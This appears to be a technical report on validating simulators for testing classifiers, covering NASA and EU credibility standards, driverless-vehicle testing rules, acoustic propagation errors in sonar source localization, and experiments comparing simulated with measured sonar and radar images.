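NASA's standard addresses extrapolation by rating credibility on a scale from 0 to 4. According to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a guide from the software company Validas, the top level for validation requires all outputs to compare well with data from the real system across its full operation. If the navy has never compared a simulator with measurements from muddy bays, the simulator couldn't reach that level for use there. A decision-maker can see from the score that supporting evidence is missing, but the score doesn't estimate the error.

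The European Commission's assessment is more ambitious. It must define the "envelope" in which a manufacturer may use the simulator, but it also requires enough validation scenarios to conclude that the simulator will perform the same way in others. The Commission gives no method for proving this, and no finite set of comparisons could prove it without assumptions about the physics between and beyond the tested scenarios.

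It does provide a way to be cautious. The manufacturer must carry the uncertainties through to the results, compare different modelling approaches where possible, and add safety margins that reflect the total uncertainty. If two sound-propagation programs differ by 4 dB in the muddy bay, the navy should allow for an error of at least 4 dB. Agreement between the programs would be less informative, since both may leave out the same effect.

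### Virtual tests in driving regulation

The 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles allows a manufacturer to support its application with simulations, particularly of scenarios that are difficult to stage on a track or a road. The manufacturer has to demonstrate that the simulator is valid for the scenario concerned, partly by showing how well its results match physical tests. This is hardest for the scenarios where simulation is most useful, because if a crash is too dangerous to stage, the manufacturer has to check the simulator against a milder physical test.

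The European Commission therefore rules out approval based "solely on computer simulations". The approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of real tests, and may omit only those outside the conditions the vehicle is designed for. The table gives examples.

| Place | Subject | Examples of required cases |
|---|---|---|
| Track | Lane keeping | At least five minutes, with another vehicle close alongside |
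| Track | Collision avoidance | A pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist at 15 km/h |
| Track | Harmless objects | No emergency braking for a manhole lid or small branch |
| Track | Following | The vehicle ahead brakes hard to a standstill |
| Road | Junctions | T-junctions, crossroads and roundabouts |
| Road | Traffic rules | Roadworks, changing speed limits and an officer's signals |
| Road | Parking | Slopes, and another vehicle cutting into the space |

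The track tests also include lane changes and vehicles that cut in or swerve away to reveal an obstacle. The manufacturer must still satisfy the authority that the vehicle remains safely controlled in untested conditions, where simulated evidence matters most. After approval, the manufacturer must report every year on whether performance on the road is consistent with the earlier assessment.

The rules became more detailed in March 2026, when the European Commission prepared to lift a limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year, starting with automated valet parking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds tests in which the smallest object the system must detect lies behind a curve or at either end of a ramp. Another test uses objects that are hard for the sensors to detect, such as those that contrast weakly with the background. The amendment does not change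 the credibility assessment for simulators.

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted identical sets of global rules for self-driving cars under two international agreements, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. One set, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. Member countries have six months from 30 July to object (United Nations, 2026), and the regulation should take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The other set is a global technical regulation. Each country then starts its own process for adopting it, and may decline if it gives written reasons, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency.

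The technical regulation requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It appears to prescribe less about those tests than the EU does. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Japan's representative told the forum in March that both sets of rules rely more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods. An amendment proposed in June would make manufacturers document each simulator's scope and limitations. Its detailed provisions on track testing would apply when such testing "is conducted or required", according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary.

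UN officials are also considering whether other vehicle rules should allow virtual tests in place of physical ones. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a workshop on the idea did not settle how credible virtual tests must be or how to handle uncertainties and safety margins.

### Can a good process produce a bad prediction?

ESRD, an engineering software company, describes the charts that NASA recommends for reporting credibility as "ordinal assessments of process maturity". Level 3 is better than level 2, but neither can be converted into an error in decibels or a number of missed mines. A team could have trained staff, careful records and thoroughly checked code, and still use a simulator that leaves out marine growth.

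The same objection applies to the EU assessment. The manufacturer chooses the accuracy threshold for its own simulator, although it must justify the choice. The authority must review the documents but may decide not to run physical tests of the simulator.

Defenders of the standards can answer that a numerical comparison means little without knowing how it was produced. Suppose the navy's records show perfect agreement at 75 dB. If the engineers adjusted the absorption until the program gave 75, the agreement is no evidence of accuracy. If they have since changed the program, the agreement was obtained with a version that nobody uses any more. The Commission requires manufacturers to document how they calibrated the simulator and to trace each result to a particular version, which lets an outsider find both problems.

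Keeping records is necessary, but it doesn't show that a simulator predicts accurately. That requires comparing its predictions with new measurements, preferably ones its developers didn't choose. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, includes this comparison in *Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025). The carmaker first compares its simulator with its own physical tests, then predicts results across a grid of test cases. Euro NCAP then tests the real car on cases it picks at random from the grid.

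If a tenth of the predictions on a large grid were wrong, ten random tests would have about a 65% chance of exposing at least one error, and thirty would have about a 96% chance. The navy could run similar tests by having an independent team lay dummy mines at random places after the engineers have handed in their predictions. These tests would be limited to waters the team can reach and to dummies that resemble the real mines.

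## Errors in ocean propagation models and their effect on sonar processing

Simulated sonar tests rely on a propagation model, a program that takes a description of the ocean and computes how sound travels through it from a source to a receiver. The description is never exact, and much of the evidence on how much this matters comes from a related task, locating a sound source from the signals at a line of hydrophones. Researchers have trained systems for this task entirely on simulated oceans and then tested them at sea, where they usually knew the source's true position.

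### How sound reaches a receiver

Sound from an underwater source usually reaches a receiver several times, because some of it travels directly and some bounces off the surface or bottom, once or many times. *UA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for audio-language models, points out that a real recording combines the source with these effects, which makes it hard to isolate how the water changed a known sound. A simulator computes the source and the propagation effects separately, so its user can change one and hold the other fixed.

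The sound-speed profile determines how the paths bend, because sound turns towards water where it travels more slowly. If the speed falls by 1 m/s for every 10 metres of depth, a nearly horizontal ray follows an arc with a radius of about 15 km. With this profile, the direct path between two points 2 km apart at the same depth arches about 33 metres above the straight line.

Water depth sets the length of the sound paths that bounce. The seabed determines how much sound remains after each bounce and how much the bounce shifts its phase. If sound travels at 1,500 m/s in the water and 1,650 m/s in sand, the sand reflects nearly all the sound that strikes it at less than about 25 degrees from the horizontal. Sound can travel more slowly in soft mud than in the water above, in which case nearly all the sound that strikes the mud at one particular shallow angle enters it.

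### An error of two metres

Take a source and a receiver 2,000 metres apart, both 50 metres above a flat bottom, in water with a constant sound speed of 1,500 m/s. The direct path is 2,000 metres long. The path that bounces once off the bottom is as long as a straight line from the source's mirror image, which lies 100 metres below the receiver's level:

√(2,000² + 100²) ≈ 2,002.50 metres

Now suppose that the bottom is really 2 metres deeper than the simulator assumes, while the source and receiver stay where they are. Both are then 52 metres above the bottom, and the bounced path is

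√(2,000² + 104²) ≈ 2,002.70 metres

The simulated length of this path is off by about 0.204 metres. At 3 kHz the wavelength is 0.5 metres, so the phase of the reflected sound relative to the direct sound is off by 0.41 of a cycle. At 300 Hz the wavelength is 5 metres, and the phase error is only 0.04 of a cycle.

Suppose the bottom reflects sound at half its amplitude without shifting its phase. At 3 kHz, the simulated paths differ by almost exactly five wavelengths, so the two sounds reinforce each other and their total amplitude is 1.5 times that of the direct sound. In the real water, they are nearly half a cycle out of phase and the total is 0.65, which is 7 decibels weaker. At 300 Hz, the simulated paths differ by half a wavelength, so the sounds partly cancel and the total is 0.50. The real total is 0.53, which is half a decibel stronger.

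An engineer who tested this simulator only at 300 Hz would find it accurate to within half a decibel and miss the error at 3 kHz. The simulator's domain of validity should therefore include frequency, along with depth and seabed type.

### What ray and mode programs compute

A ray program such as Bellhop follows many narrow beams of sound from the source, bends them according to the sound-speed profile and reflects them at the boundaries. For each path that reaches the receiver, it computes an arrival time, an angle and a strength. The method is fast and easy to interpret, but because it treats sound as travelling along lines, it is least accurate where the wavelength matters, for example where sound leaks into a region that no ray enters, or where the water is only a few wavelengths deep.

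KRAKEN and ORCA are normal-mode programs. Between the surface and the bottom, sound can travel a long way only in certain vertical patterns, called modes, much as a guitar string can vibrate only in certain shapes. Each program finds the modes for the given layers of water and sediment and adds them up, with each mode moving outwards at its own speed. The number of modes is at most about twice the water depth divided by the wavelength. In 75 metres of water that is 10 modes at 100 Hz, 300 at 3 kHz and 10,000 at 100 kHz, so these programs are best suited to low frequencies.

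ORCA also assumes that the depth and the layers stay the same from source to receiver, but real seafloors slope. Either kind of program leaves out anything its user hasn't described, such as surface waves or a change in the water during a recording.

### Matched-field processing

Before neural networks, the main way to exploit this physics was matched-field processing, which locates a source by comparing the received sound with simulated versions of it. Chen (2021), in *Ambient Acoustics as Indicator of Environmental Change in the Beaufort Sea*, credits Bucker with the conventional form and describes its steps. The user runs a propagation model once for every candidate position and stores the simulated signal at each hydrophone. Each signal is a complex number, which records both amplitude and phase. The program scales the simulated and measured sets so that only relative values along the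 array count, and then scores each candidate. For a single snippet of sound, the score is

score = |Σ R*ₗ pₗ|²

where pₗ is the measured signal at hydrophone l and R*ₗ is the complex conjugate of the simulated one. A perfect match scores 1. In practice the program averages over many snippets, and the candidate with the highest score is the estimate.

For two hydrophones that receive equally strong signals, the score is the squared cosine of half the model's error in the phase difference between them. The true position still scores 0.98 if the error is 0.04 of a cycle, but at 0.41 of a cycle it scores only 0.08, and some wrong position will probably score higher. Weiss and colleagues, who applied the chi-square bound to localization, call the method "highly sensitive to model mismatch".

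In the early 1990s, Ozard and colleagues tried using neural networks to distinguish sources at different ranges and depths in simulated matched-field data. After the ADVENT'99 sea trial, Siderius and colleagues studied how fluctuations in sound speed make estimates of seabed properties uncertain. Matched-field processing can produce such estimates by treating the seabed properties, rather than the source's position, as the unknown.

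### Networks trained on a simulated Arctic

Chen and Schmidt (2021), in *Model-based convolutional neural network approach to underwater source-range estimation*, asked whether a network trained on simulated fields would tolerate errors in the assumed ocean environment better than matched-field processing. Their first case was the Beaufort Sea, where a line of 32 hydrophones recorded noise from the ice in March 2016. Warm Pacific water at a depth of about 70 metres creates a local peak of varying height in the sound-speed profile there.

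They simulated an 850 Hz source just under the ice every 10 metres from 3 to 50 km, using the profile measured during the experiment. Matched-field processing and two networks all used these simulated fields. One network sorted sources into 500-metre range bins, and the other gave the range as a number. The researchers then raised or lowered the peak in the profile and simulated 1,000 new sources at random ranges for each altered profile.

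With the exact profile, the three methods did about equally well. All three got worse as the profile changed, but the networks got worse by less. At the largest change, which exceeded the natural variation seen in the Beaufort Sea, the networks placed 3 to 20 percentage points more of the sources within 1 km of the truth, and their average error was 2.5 to 5 km smaller.

Chen traced this difference to how each method represents neighbouring ranges. In an example with the source at 33 km and the exact profile, the simulated field for 33 km matched perfectly, and the match worsened very quickly on either side. When the profile was slightly wrong, every range matched about equally badly, so the best match could be almost anywhere. Lowering the profile's peak by 0.1% was enough to produce a very inaccurate answer. The networks represent sources at 32.5 and 33 km similarly, so a small disturbance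 usually moves their answer only a short distance. However, this also makes them less certain of the correct range when the ocean model is exact. A simulated test in a perfectly known ocean would show this lower certainty but not the networks' tolerance of errors in the profile.

On about eight hours of real ice noise, the ten-minute averages from matched-field processing strayed up to about 20 km from the expected range of 30 to 50 km. The estimates from the network that output a single number were mostly between 25 and 40 km. This is weak evidence that the network works, because nobody knew exactly where the noise came from, and a program that always output 35 km would also have matched the expected range. That range was based on the location of a ridge in the ice and on modelling of the noise itself.

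### The same method off California

The second case has a much better check. In the SWellEx-96 experiment off San Diego in 1996, a ship towed a 109 Hz source at a depth of 9 metres past a line of 21 hydrophones, and GPS recorded its distance from them. Chen and Schmidt simulated a flat bottom at 216.5 metres, the depth at the hydrophones, but the depth along the ship's track varied from about 180 to 220 metres.

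| Method | Estimates within 1 km | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-field processing | 57.5% | 1.73 km |
| Network choosing a range bin | 70.7% | 1.41 km |
| Network giving a number | 37.8% | 1.40 km |

The network that chose a bin had also done best in simulated tests with the seabed up to 3 metres too shallow or too deep. The other network's training penalized large errors most heavily, so it rarely made a huge mistake but was often moderately wrong, and fewer than half of its estimates were within 1 km.

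All three methods also overestimated the distance for much of the track, with errors of about 1 km or more for matched-field processing and the bin-choosing network. Chen attributes this to a known "mirage" effect, in which a source appears farther away when the bottom is shallower than modelled. The methods shared this error because they all relied on the same wrong depth.

### Errors that a held-out simulation misses

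In *Learning location and seabed type from a moving mid-frequency source*, Neilsen, Escobar-Amado and Acree (2021) trained networks to estimate a towed source's speed, depth and closest distance to a hydrophone array, and to identify the type of seabed. The networks used the changing loudness of five tones between 2 and 4 kHz at 16 hydrophones. The researchers generated 6,600 training examples with ORCA, using three measured sound-speed profiles and four seabeds ranging from deep mud to sand. They trained six versions of the network 20 times each to see how much the results depended on the random starting point.

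They first tested the networks on simulated examples held back from training, then on simulated oceans that differed from the training oceans. The table gives approximate average errors.

| Simulated ocean | Closest distance | Speed | Source depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | Under 5% | Under 5% | Under 5% |
| Profiles slightly offset | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| One constant sound speed, water depth off by up to 0.5 m | 10% | 10% | 25% |
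| Other constant sound speeds | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Sound speed falling with depth | Over 30% | 15% | 40% |

The held-out examples, which came from the same three profiles and four seabeds as the training data, did not reveal this. Some outputs were also much more fragile than others in the altered oceans. Source depth was the most fragile, which makes physical sense because each mode's vertical pattern changes with the profile and the seabed.

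Accuracy in identifying the seabed type fell from over 99% to somewhere above 70% in the oceans with altered profiles. Another test used six seabeds that were not among the four in the training data. The better networks generally classified the muddy seabeds as mud and the sandy ones as sand or silt, but their estimates of distance, speed and depth became more variable and tended to be too low.

The team then used recordings from the 2017 Seabed Characterization Experiment, held over a muddy area off New England. The source was about 45 metres deep and moved at about 3 knots. On six recordings, the networks estimated the speed at close to 3 knots and the depth at about 30 to 40 metres. They underestimated the closest distance but could tell near passes from far ones. Neilsen and colleagues connect the low depth estimates to errors in the simulated profile or seabed, because the altered simulations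 had produced the same bias.

The network may have estimated speed and depth without using the sound. Its training speeds ran from 1 to 5 knots and its training depths from 5 to 65 metres. A network that always answered with the midpoints, 3 knots and 35 metres, would have given almost the same estimates. The six recordings can't rule this out because the source was at the same speed and depth in all of them.

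Castro-Correa, Badiey and Neilsen (2021), in *Impact of data augmentation on supervised learning for a moving mid-frequency source*, trained an 18-layer network on the same simulations. In the first three altered oceans, its typical speed error was under 0.4 knots, compared with about 1.2 for always answering with the midpoint (if the test values were evenly spread). Its distance error was about 100 metres, compared with about 290. Its depth error was mostly under 15 metres, but always answering 35 metres would give an error of about 17. The network had clearly learned to estimate speed and distance, but its depth estimates in an altered ocean were only a little better than giving the same answer every time.

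Castro-Correa and colleagues also tried nine ways of distorting the training data so that the network would rely less on fine detail. Five of them, including stretching the recordings in time and blanking out blocks of time or frequency, cut the errors by about 20%. Adding random noise made no significant difference in the simulated tests but reduced the error in speed on the sea recordings.

### Adapting to the ocean as it is

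Since any one simulated ocean is likely to be wrong, a network can be trained on many. *Deep-learning source localization using multi-frequency magnitude-only data* (2019) describes 50-layer networks trained on a huge number of simulated fields to cope with an uncertain seabed. Another approach uses real recordings with unknown source positions. In *Deep unsupervised adversarial domain adaptation for underwater source range estimation*, Long, Zhou and colleagues first train a network on labelled simulations and then adjust part of it with unlabelled measurements.

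In *Joint Source-Environment Adaptation of Data-Driven Underwater Acoustic Source Ranging*, Kari, Vishnu and Singer (2025) correct a trained network's range estimates during use, without labels or the original training data. Their network assigns a probability to each of 82 range bins. These probabilities usually have one clear peak in a familiar ocean, but in an unfamiliar one they often have several, and the highest may be far from the true range.

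The method treats an answer as certain if its highest peak is at least ten times as high as the next. It uses these answers to learn how loud this source is at different distances. For each uncertain answer, it then picks the peak whose distance best fits the measured loudness. Loudness falls with distance in almost any ocean. It gives only a rough estimate of distance, but that is often enough to choose between two peaks several kilometres apart.

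Kari and colleagues tested this on sea recordings from SWellEx-96. The average error was 2.39 km for matched-field processing, 1.75 km for the unadapted network and 1.43 km for the adapted one. Adaptation raised the share of estimates within 20% of the true distance from 39% to 43%. Chen and Schmidt had already reached 1.41 km on data from the same experiment without adaptation, so the gain of about 0.3 km is no larger than the difference between the two teams' unadapted networks. Because the teams processed the recordings differently, the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that choices in building a network can matter as much as adapting it.

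The rest of their evidence comes from a second simulation, in which they trained networks on one KRAKEN ocean and tested them on others with a different depth, sound-speed profile or sediment, or with an underwater hill. Most tests added real ocean noise to the simulated signals. Adaptation improved on the ordinary network in each case. When the sound speed was wrong, however, matched-field processing beat all the networks, the opposite of what Chen and Schmidt found in the simulated Arctic. This is likely due in part to distance. The Arctic sound travelled up to about 28,000 wavelengths and the Californian sound only about 650, so the same percentage error in speed has a far larger effect in the Arctic. A network's advantage in one simulated ocean may therefore not hold in another.

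Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry–Time Graph Attention for 3-D TOA Localization in Underwater Acoustic Sensor Networks*, try to locate targets without using the current sound-speed profile. Their network uses the arrival times at five stations to locate a target within a cube 1 km on a side. They trained it on ten profiles from the South China Sea and tested it on two others, where its typical error was between 0.3 and 1 metre, depending on the timing noise. The network does not adapt during use, and they did not test it at sea. One ray-tracing method produced all the arrival times, for direct paths only.

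Another option is to compare features of the sound field that are less sensitive to errors in the model. *Observation of stable components of the sound field in Lake Kinneret* (2026) uses a transform that separates the received sound by depth, direction and time. The calculated patterns closely resemble those measured in the lake, and the researchers use these patterns to locate the source. A simulated test should also be more reliable if the system under test relies on these stable features.

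Training on simulated data can work well at sea in favourable conditions. In *Source Ranging Using Ensemble Convolutional Networks in the Direct Zone*, networks trained only on simulations estimated distances in the deep South China Sea with an average error of 1.0 km, or 7.9%, out to 30 km. The receiver was very deep and within range of sound travelling directly from the source, so the estimates probably depended less on the seabed than they would in shallow water.

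### From locating a source to recognizing a target

The navy can copy the most useful part of these experiments directly by generating test images with a sound speed, depth or sediment that differs from those in the training images, and checking which of the classifier's results change. Uncertain answers may also be a sign of error in the assumed ocean. In Kari and colleagues' simulations, the share of answers with several peaks rose with that error. The navy could compare how often its classifier gives uncertain answers on simulated and real chips without labelling any of them. A low share of uncertain answers would not prove much, since a classifier can be confidently wrong.

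The sizes of these errors do not carry over to mine-hunting sonars, which work at much shorter range and higher frequency, often around 100 kHz. Their short pulses can also separate paths that a continuous tone would mix. If a vehicle 15 metres above the bottom in 30 metres of water images the seabed 100 metres away, an echo that returns via the surface travels about 8.5 metres farther than the direct echo, so it appears about 4 metres beyond its true position. Some of these misplaced echoes fall in a mine's shadow and make it less dark. If the water is 2 metres deeper than the simulator assumes, they appear about 5 metres beyond their true positions instead. That difference would probably not change the classifier's answer, although the same depth error causes a 7-decibel loss at 3 kHz in the two-path example.

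An error in sound speed can do more harm, because a SAS combines echoes from many positions. At 100 kHz, with a target 100 metres away and a stretch of track 15 metres long, a 1% error in the assumed speed puts the echoes from the ends of the track about three-quarters of a cycle out of step with those from the middle. The image blurs unless the software corrects for this. A simulator that uses the same speed to create and process the echoes does not reproduce this blur, so Park and colleagues deliberately introduced a slightly wrong speed.

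Detecting a target may also be less sensitive to the ocean than locating one. *Angle-distance decomposition based on deep learning for active sonar detection* (2025) reports AUCs of 97.2%, 96.3% and 97.3% in simulated oceans 1,000, 100 and 2,000 metres deep, so the shallow ocean was only slightly harder than the others. These figures come from simulation alone, and AUC does not depend on the alarm threshold.

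The localization trials do not test two parts of a sonar image: the background and the target's echo. Locating a distant source depends on sound that the seabed reflects forwards, while the background consists of sound that the seabed scatters back towards the vehicle, so a model can predict the reflected sound correctly and still get the background wrong. In the trials off California and New England, the source was a loudspeaker with a known output, so the trials did not require simulating how sound bounces off a steel casing or enters it. A propagation model that passed every trial could therefore still give the classifier the wrong mine echo.

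## Experiments with simulated and measured sonar and radar images

Researchers check simulated backgrounds and simulated target echoes by comparing whole images. Some train a network to tell simulated images from measured ones. Others train a classifier on simulated targets and test it on real ones. Only a few report the same classifier's scores on both simulated and measured test images, although the navy needs to know how much those scores differ before it relies on a simulated test.

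### Telling simulated images from measured ones

A discriminator test measures realism by training a model to tell simulated examples from real ones, or by asking an existing model to do so, as researchers do with language model transcripts. If the model does no better than guessing, it has found no difference it can use.

Blanford and Williams ran such a test on scenes they controlled almost completely. They used a laboratory sonar that works in air, with a loudspeaker and four microphones that move along a 5-metre rail in 5-millimetre steps. The targets were seven solid plastic spheres, each 10 centimetres across, on a flat board. They then removed the spheres and covered the board with plastic pellets to make a rough background. They swept the pellets with a broom between scans so that no two backgrounds were alike.

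The researchers simulated the same scenes with the program that Park and colleagues used for lobster traps. The simulated and measured data had the same calibration and positions, so the researchers could add the echoes of a simulated sphere to those of a measured background, or the reverse. This let them test the target model and the background model separately.

Fourteen small networks, with between 641 and 11,057 adjustable parameters, then sorted the images into simulated and measured. The researchers converted each network's AUC, p, into a fidelity score:

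α = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is the entropy, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability p. It is 1 if the network performs at chance and 0 if it separates the images perfectly.

A high score can still allow a large error in a simulated detection rate. Suppose the navy's classifier finds 90% of simulated mines but only 80% of real ones. It can serve as a discriminator if we call an image of a mine "simulated" whenever the classifier reports a mine. That rule is right about 90% of the simulated mines and wrong about 80% of the real ones, so its AUC is (1 + 0.9 − 0.8)/2 = 0.55. The best possible discriminator must do at least as well, so if its AUC is p, the two detection rates can differ by at most 2p − 1.

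| AUC of the best discriminator | Fidelity score | Largest possible difference in detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 points |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 10 points |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 40 points |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 80 points |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 98 points |

With a score of 0.99, the error could therefore be as large as ten percentage points, twice what the navy said it could tolerate. This limit holds only for the best possible discriminator, and a network that fails to separate the images may be too small or have had too few training examples. A high AUC also does not prove that the detection rates differ, because the discriminator may rely on details that the navy's classifier ignores.

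When the images showed only spheres, Blanford and Williams's networks distinguished simulated images from measured ones perfectly or almost perfectly. The researchers suggest that their formula may have contributed, because it assumed a rigid, smooth sphere, while real polyurethane vibrates and has a slightly rough surface. Another possible cause they give is that they modeled the loudspeaker's beam as it is at 10 kHz, although the pulse swept from 30 kHz down to 10 kHz.

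They then added the measured pellet background to both kinds of image. Most of the networks did worse, so the sphere model's fidelity score rose even though the model had not changed. Adding measured spheres to simulated and measured backgrounds also raised the background models' scores.

Blanford and Williams infer that cruder models may be good enough for more complicated scenes. That is reasonable if the classifier is about as capable as the discriminators and always works against a similar background. But the simulated sphere still contained the error, which would be easy to detect again on a smooth bottom. The combined images also had no shadows on the pellets, because the researchers had recorded the pellets without the spheres in the way. In *Considerations for Modeling Backgrounds in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, Blanford and Williams (2025) write that an object's echo and shadow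 make detection and classification possible.

One result in the 2024 paper is unusable as it stands. The simulator represents the pellets as randomly placed points, and the researchers tried five densities, from 0.55 to 8.8 points per wavelength. The usual advice is at least eight. According to the paper, α tended to fall as the density rose, which "indicates that the apparent model fidelity is increasing". But by the paper's own definition, a lower α means that the networks recognized the simulated backgrounds more easily, so either the reported trend or its interpretation must be wrong. Most of the α scores were below 0.1, which corresponds to an AUC above about 0.987, so the networks could recognize most of the simulated backgrounds almost perfectly whether α rose or fell with density.

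### What the comparison can detect

Park and colleagues trained three discriminator networks on images from the sea to distinguish 650 measured lobster traps from 231 simulated ones, then tested them on 345 measured and 252 simulated traps. One network used the full resolution, with pixels 1.5 centimetres wide. The other two first averaged the pixels into blocks 6 or 15 centimetres wide. The full-resolution network told the images apart best, and the coarsest did worst. The coarser networks also had fewer parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from lost detail and how much from network size.

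To find out which part of the image the networks used to tell simulated images from measured ones, the researchers replaced regions of the test images with random values close to the median brightness. Masking the background made the networks less accurate, and masking the trap made them worse still. The trap's simulated echo was therefore probably the main clue, and the part of the simulator that most needed improvement. Some of the drop in accuracy may have occurred because the networks had not been trained on masked images.

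A flaw is also easier to see in some forms of the data than in others. When Park and colleagues added dents to their traps, the ordinary images changed noticeably, but the change was especially obvious after a transform that sorts the echoes by spatial frequency. In the transformed data, an undamaged trap produces crisp, isolated streaks, while a damaged one produces smeared streaks. Comparing only the ordinary images would have made the undented model look better than it was.

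The networks in both discriminator tests were tiny by current standards. In *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026) trained classifiers with 22 to 303 million parameters on measured SAS images from two locations and tested them on a third, in rotation. The best network had an average precision, which summarizes the share of alarms that are real across all thresholds, of 89.5%. A tiny network from earlier sonar research reached 55.4%, and every large network beat it. A navy choosing a classifier now would probably pick a large network, which might exploit differences that networks with a few thousand parameters can't detect.

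*Physics-Informed Simulation Framework for Realistic Sonar Image Generation and Statistical Validation* (Kamal Basha and Nambiar, 2026) compares simulated and real sonar images without using a network. Its simulator, ACOUSIM, renders an illuminated scene, uses the shadows from the light in place of acoustic shadows, and adds noise, without computing how sound travels. The researchers cropped and zoomed the simulated images to match real sonar images of planes and ships from two public data sets. They then compared histograms of brightness and of texture, meaning how each pixel differs from its neighbours.

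One of their measures was the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(i) log [P(i)/Q(i)]

P(i) is the share of real pixels in bin i of the histogram, and Q(i) is the share of simulated ones. The divergence is zero when the histograms are identical. For example, with two bins and natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.14 if half of the real pixels are dark but a quarter of the simulated ones are.

The simulator, which did not model acoustics, closely matched the texture of real sonar images, with a divergence below 0.07 in every comparison. For brightness, the divergence was 0.18 and 0.25 for planes in the two data sets, and 0.54 and 0.92 for ships, whose long hulls and shadows the simulator reproduced less well.

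Histograms don't record where pixels are in an image. Swapping the shadow behind a wreck with a patch of seabed on the side facing the sonar would leave the brightness histogram unchanged and the texture histogram nearly unchanged. No real sonar could produce that image, and a classifier that relies on the shadow being behind the object might well misclassify it. Kamal Basha and Nambiar deliberately left classifiers out of their comparison, so their figures don't show how large a divergence must be to change a detection rate.

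### Training on simulated lobster traps

Park and colleagues also tested whether simulated traps help to train a classifier. Each network was trained on 400 trap images, about the number at which performance levelled off. Of these, 0, 4, 20, 40, 100, 200, 300, 360 or all 400 were measured and the rest were simulated. The clutter was always measured. The networks were trained on clutter from three sites and tested on clutter from the fourth, together with 345 measured traps. The researchers then repeated the training without the simulated traps to compare, for example, 20 measured traps alone with the same 20 plus 380 simulated ones.

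The networks did best when all 400 traps were measured. Replacing measured traps with simulated ones generally hurt the high-capacity networks most, and Park and colleagues treat the size of the drop in performance as a measure of the simulator's error. Adding simulated traps to a fixed number of measured ones also generally made the high-capacity networks worse, even when only a few traps were measured and hundreds were simulated. For the lower-capacity networks, simulated traps tended to help only when there were very few measured ones, such as 0 or 4. The gain with four is better evidence that the simulation is useful, because with none the comparison is to a network that has never been trained on a trap.

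The makeup of the training set may explain part of this. Because all the clutter was measured, every simulated image showed a trap. With 4 measured and 396 simulated traps, a network that had learned only to recognize simulated images would classify 99% of the training traps and all of the clutter correctly, but it would never report a trap at sea, where every image is measured. In the discriminator test, the network with the most parameters and the finest detail had been the best at telling simulated images from measured ones, so the high-capacity networks were also the most able to take this shortcut.

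Researchers can make the shortcut harder to learn by training on semisynthetic images, in which only the target is simulated, like those Barngrover and colleagues studied. This removes the clues in the background but not those in the target, and Park and colleagues' networks seem to have found most of their clues in the target. Adding simulated clutter to the training set would also help, because the simulated objects would then no longer all be traps.

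The experiment may also understate how useful simulation could be in a new place. Most of the measured traps came from one site, and the researchers did not split them by site, so the training and test sets mostly showed traps from the same waters. The navy's existing images of mines come from a different seabed than the bay's. Mines simulated on the bay's kind of seabed might compare more favorably with those images than the simulated traps did with measured traps from the same site.

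### Radar classifiers trained only on simulated images

Synthetic aperture radar forms images from an aircraft or satellite in much the same way as SAS, and its public data sets allow larger tests. One, MSTAR, includes measured images of ten types of military vehicle from almost every direction. Another, SAMPLE, pairs each measured image with a simulated one, which its makers matched closely to the actual vehicle.

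In 2021, Inkawhich and colleagues trained networks only on SAMPLE's simulated images, using several known methods for improving generalization, and reached almost 95% accuracy on the measured ones. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy drops to 66% in a slightly less favourable setting. It also notes that SAMPLE covers only 70 of the 360 degrees around each vehicle and leaves out views from directly ahead, behind or the side, which may be the hardest. An army or navy would seldom have a model of an enemy's vehicle or mine as exact as those used for SAMPLE.

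Camus and colleagues made their test harder by using one generic model of each MSTAR vehicle, downloaded from the internet and not adjusted to fit the measured images. They produced two sets of training images, one with the simulator MOCEM and one with Salsa. MOCEM searches the model for simple shapes that dominate a radar echo, such as plates and corners, and calculates each one's contribution with a formula. Salsa traces rays as they bounce around the vehicle. They used the same vehicle models, materials and training method for both.

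On 3,203 measured images, the classifier trained with MOCEM was correct 80.6% of the time, the one trained with Salsa 86.4%, and the one trained on both sets 87.9%. Many of the remaining mistakes were between similar vehicles. For example, the combined classifier mistook 20% of the T-72 tanks for T-62s. The team also reports similar results in a trial with a different radar and different targets, where the people who simulated the images and trained the classifiers never saw the test data.

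Camus and colleagues found it difficult to tell the simulated images from measured ones by eye when the labels were removed. Visual inspection would therefore not have predicted the gap of almost six points between the two simulators.

They propose comparing simulators by accuracy on measured images, which works if everything else is equal, as it was here. The comparison is less informative across studies. Delhommé and colleagues also trained only on MOCEM images and reached almost 71% on MSTAR, about ten points lower. The training method can evidently matter as much as the simulator, although the two teams may also have used different vehicle models.

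In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) used the faster of the two simulators to study just one effect. Radio waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground beneath it, and the shape of the ground changes the result. They made eleven sets of training images with the same vehicles. One set left out these bounces, one had perfectly flat ground, and nine had rough ground, ranging from as smooth as tarmac to extremely rugged.

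| Ground in the training images | Accuracy on measured images |
|---|---|
| No bounces between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
| Perfectly flat | 79.4% |
| Nine rough surfaces, one at a time | 82.3% to 86.4% |
| All nine, chosen at random for each image | 86.5% |

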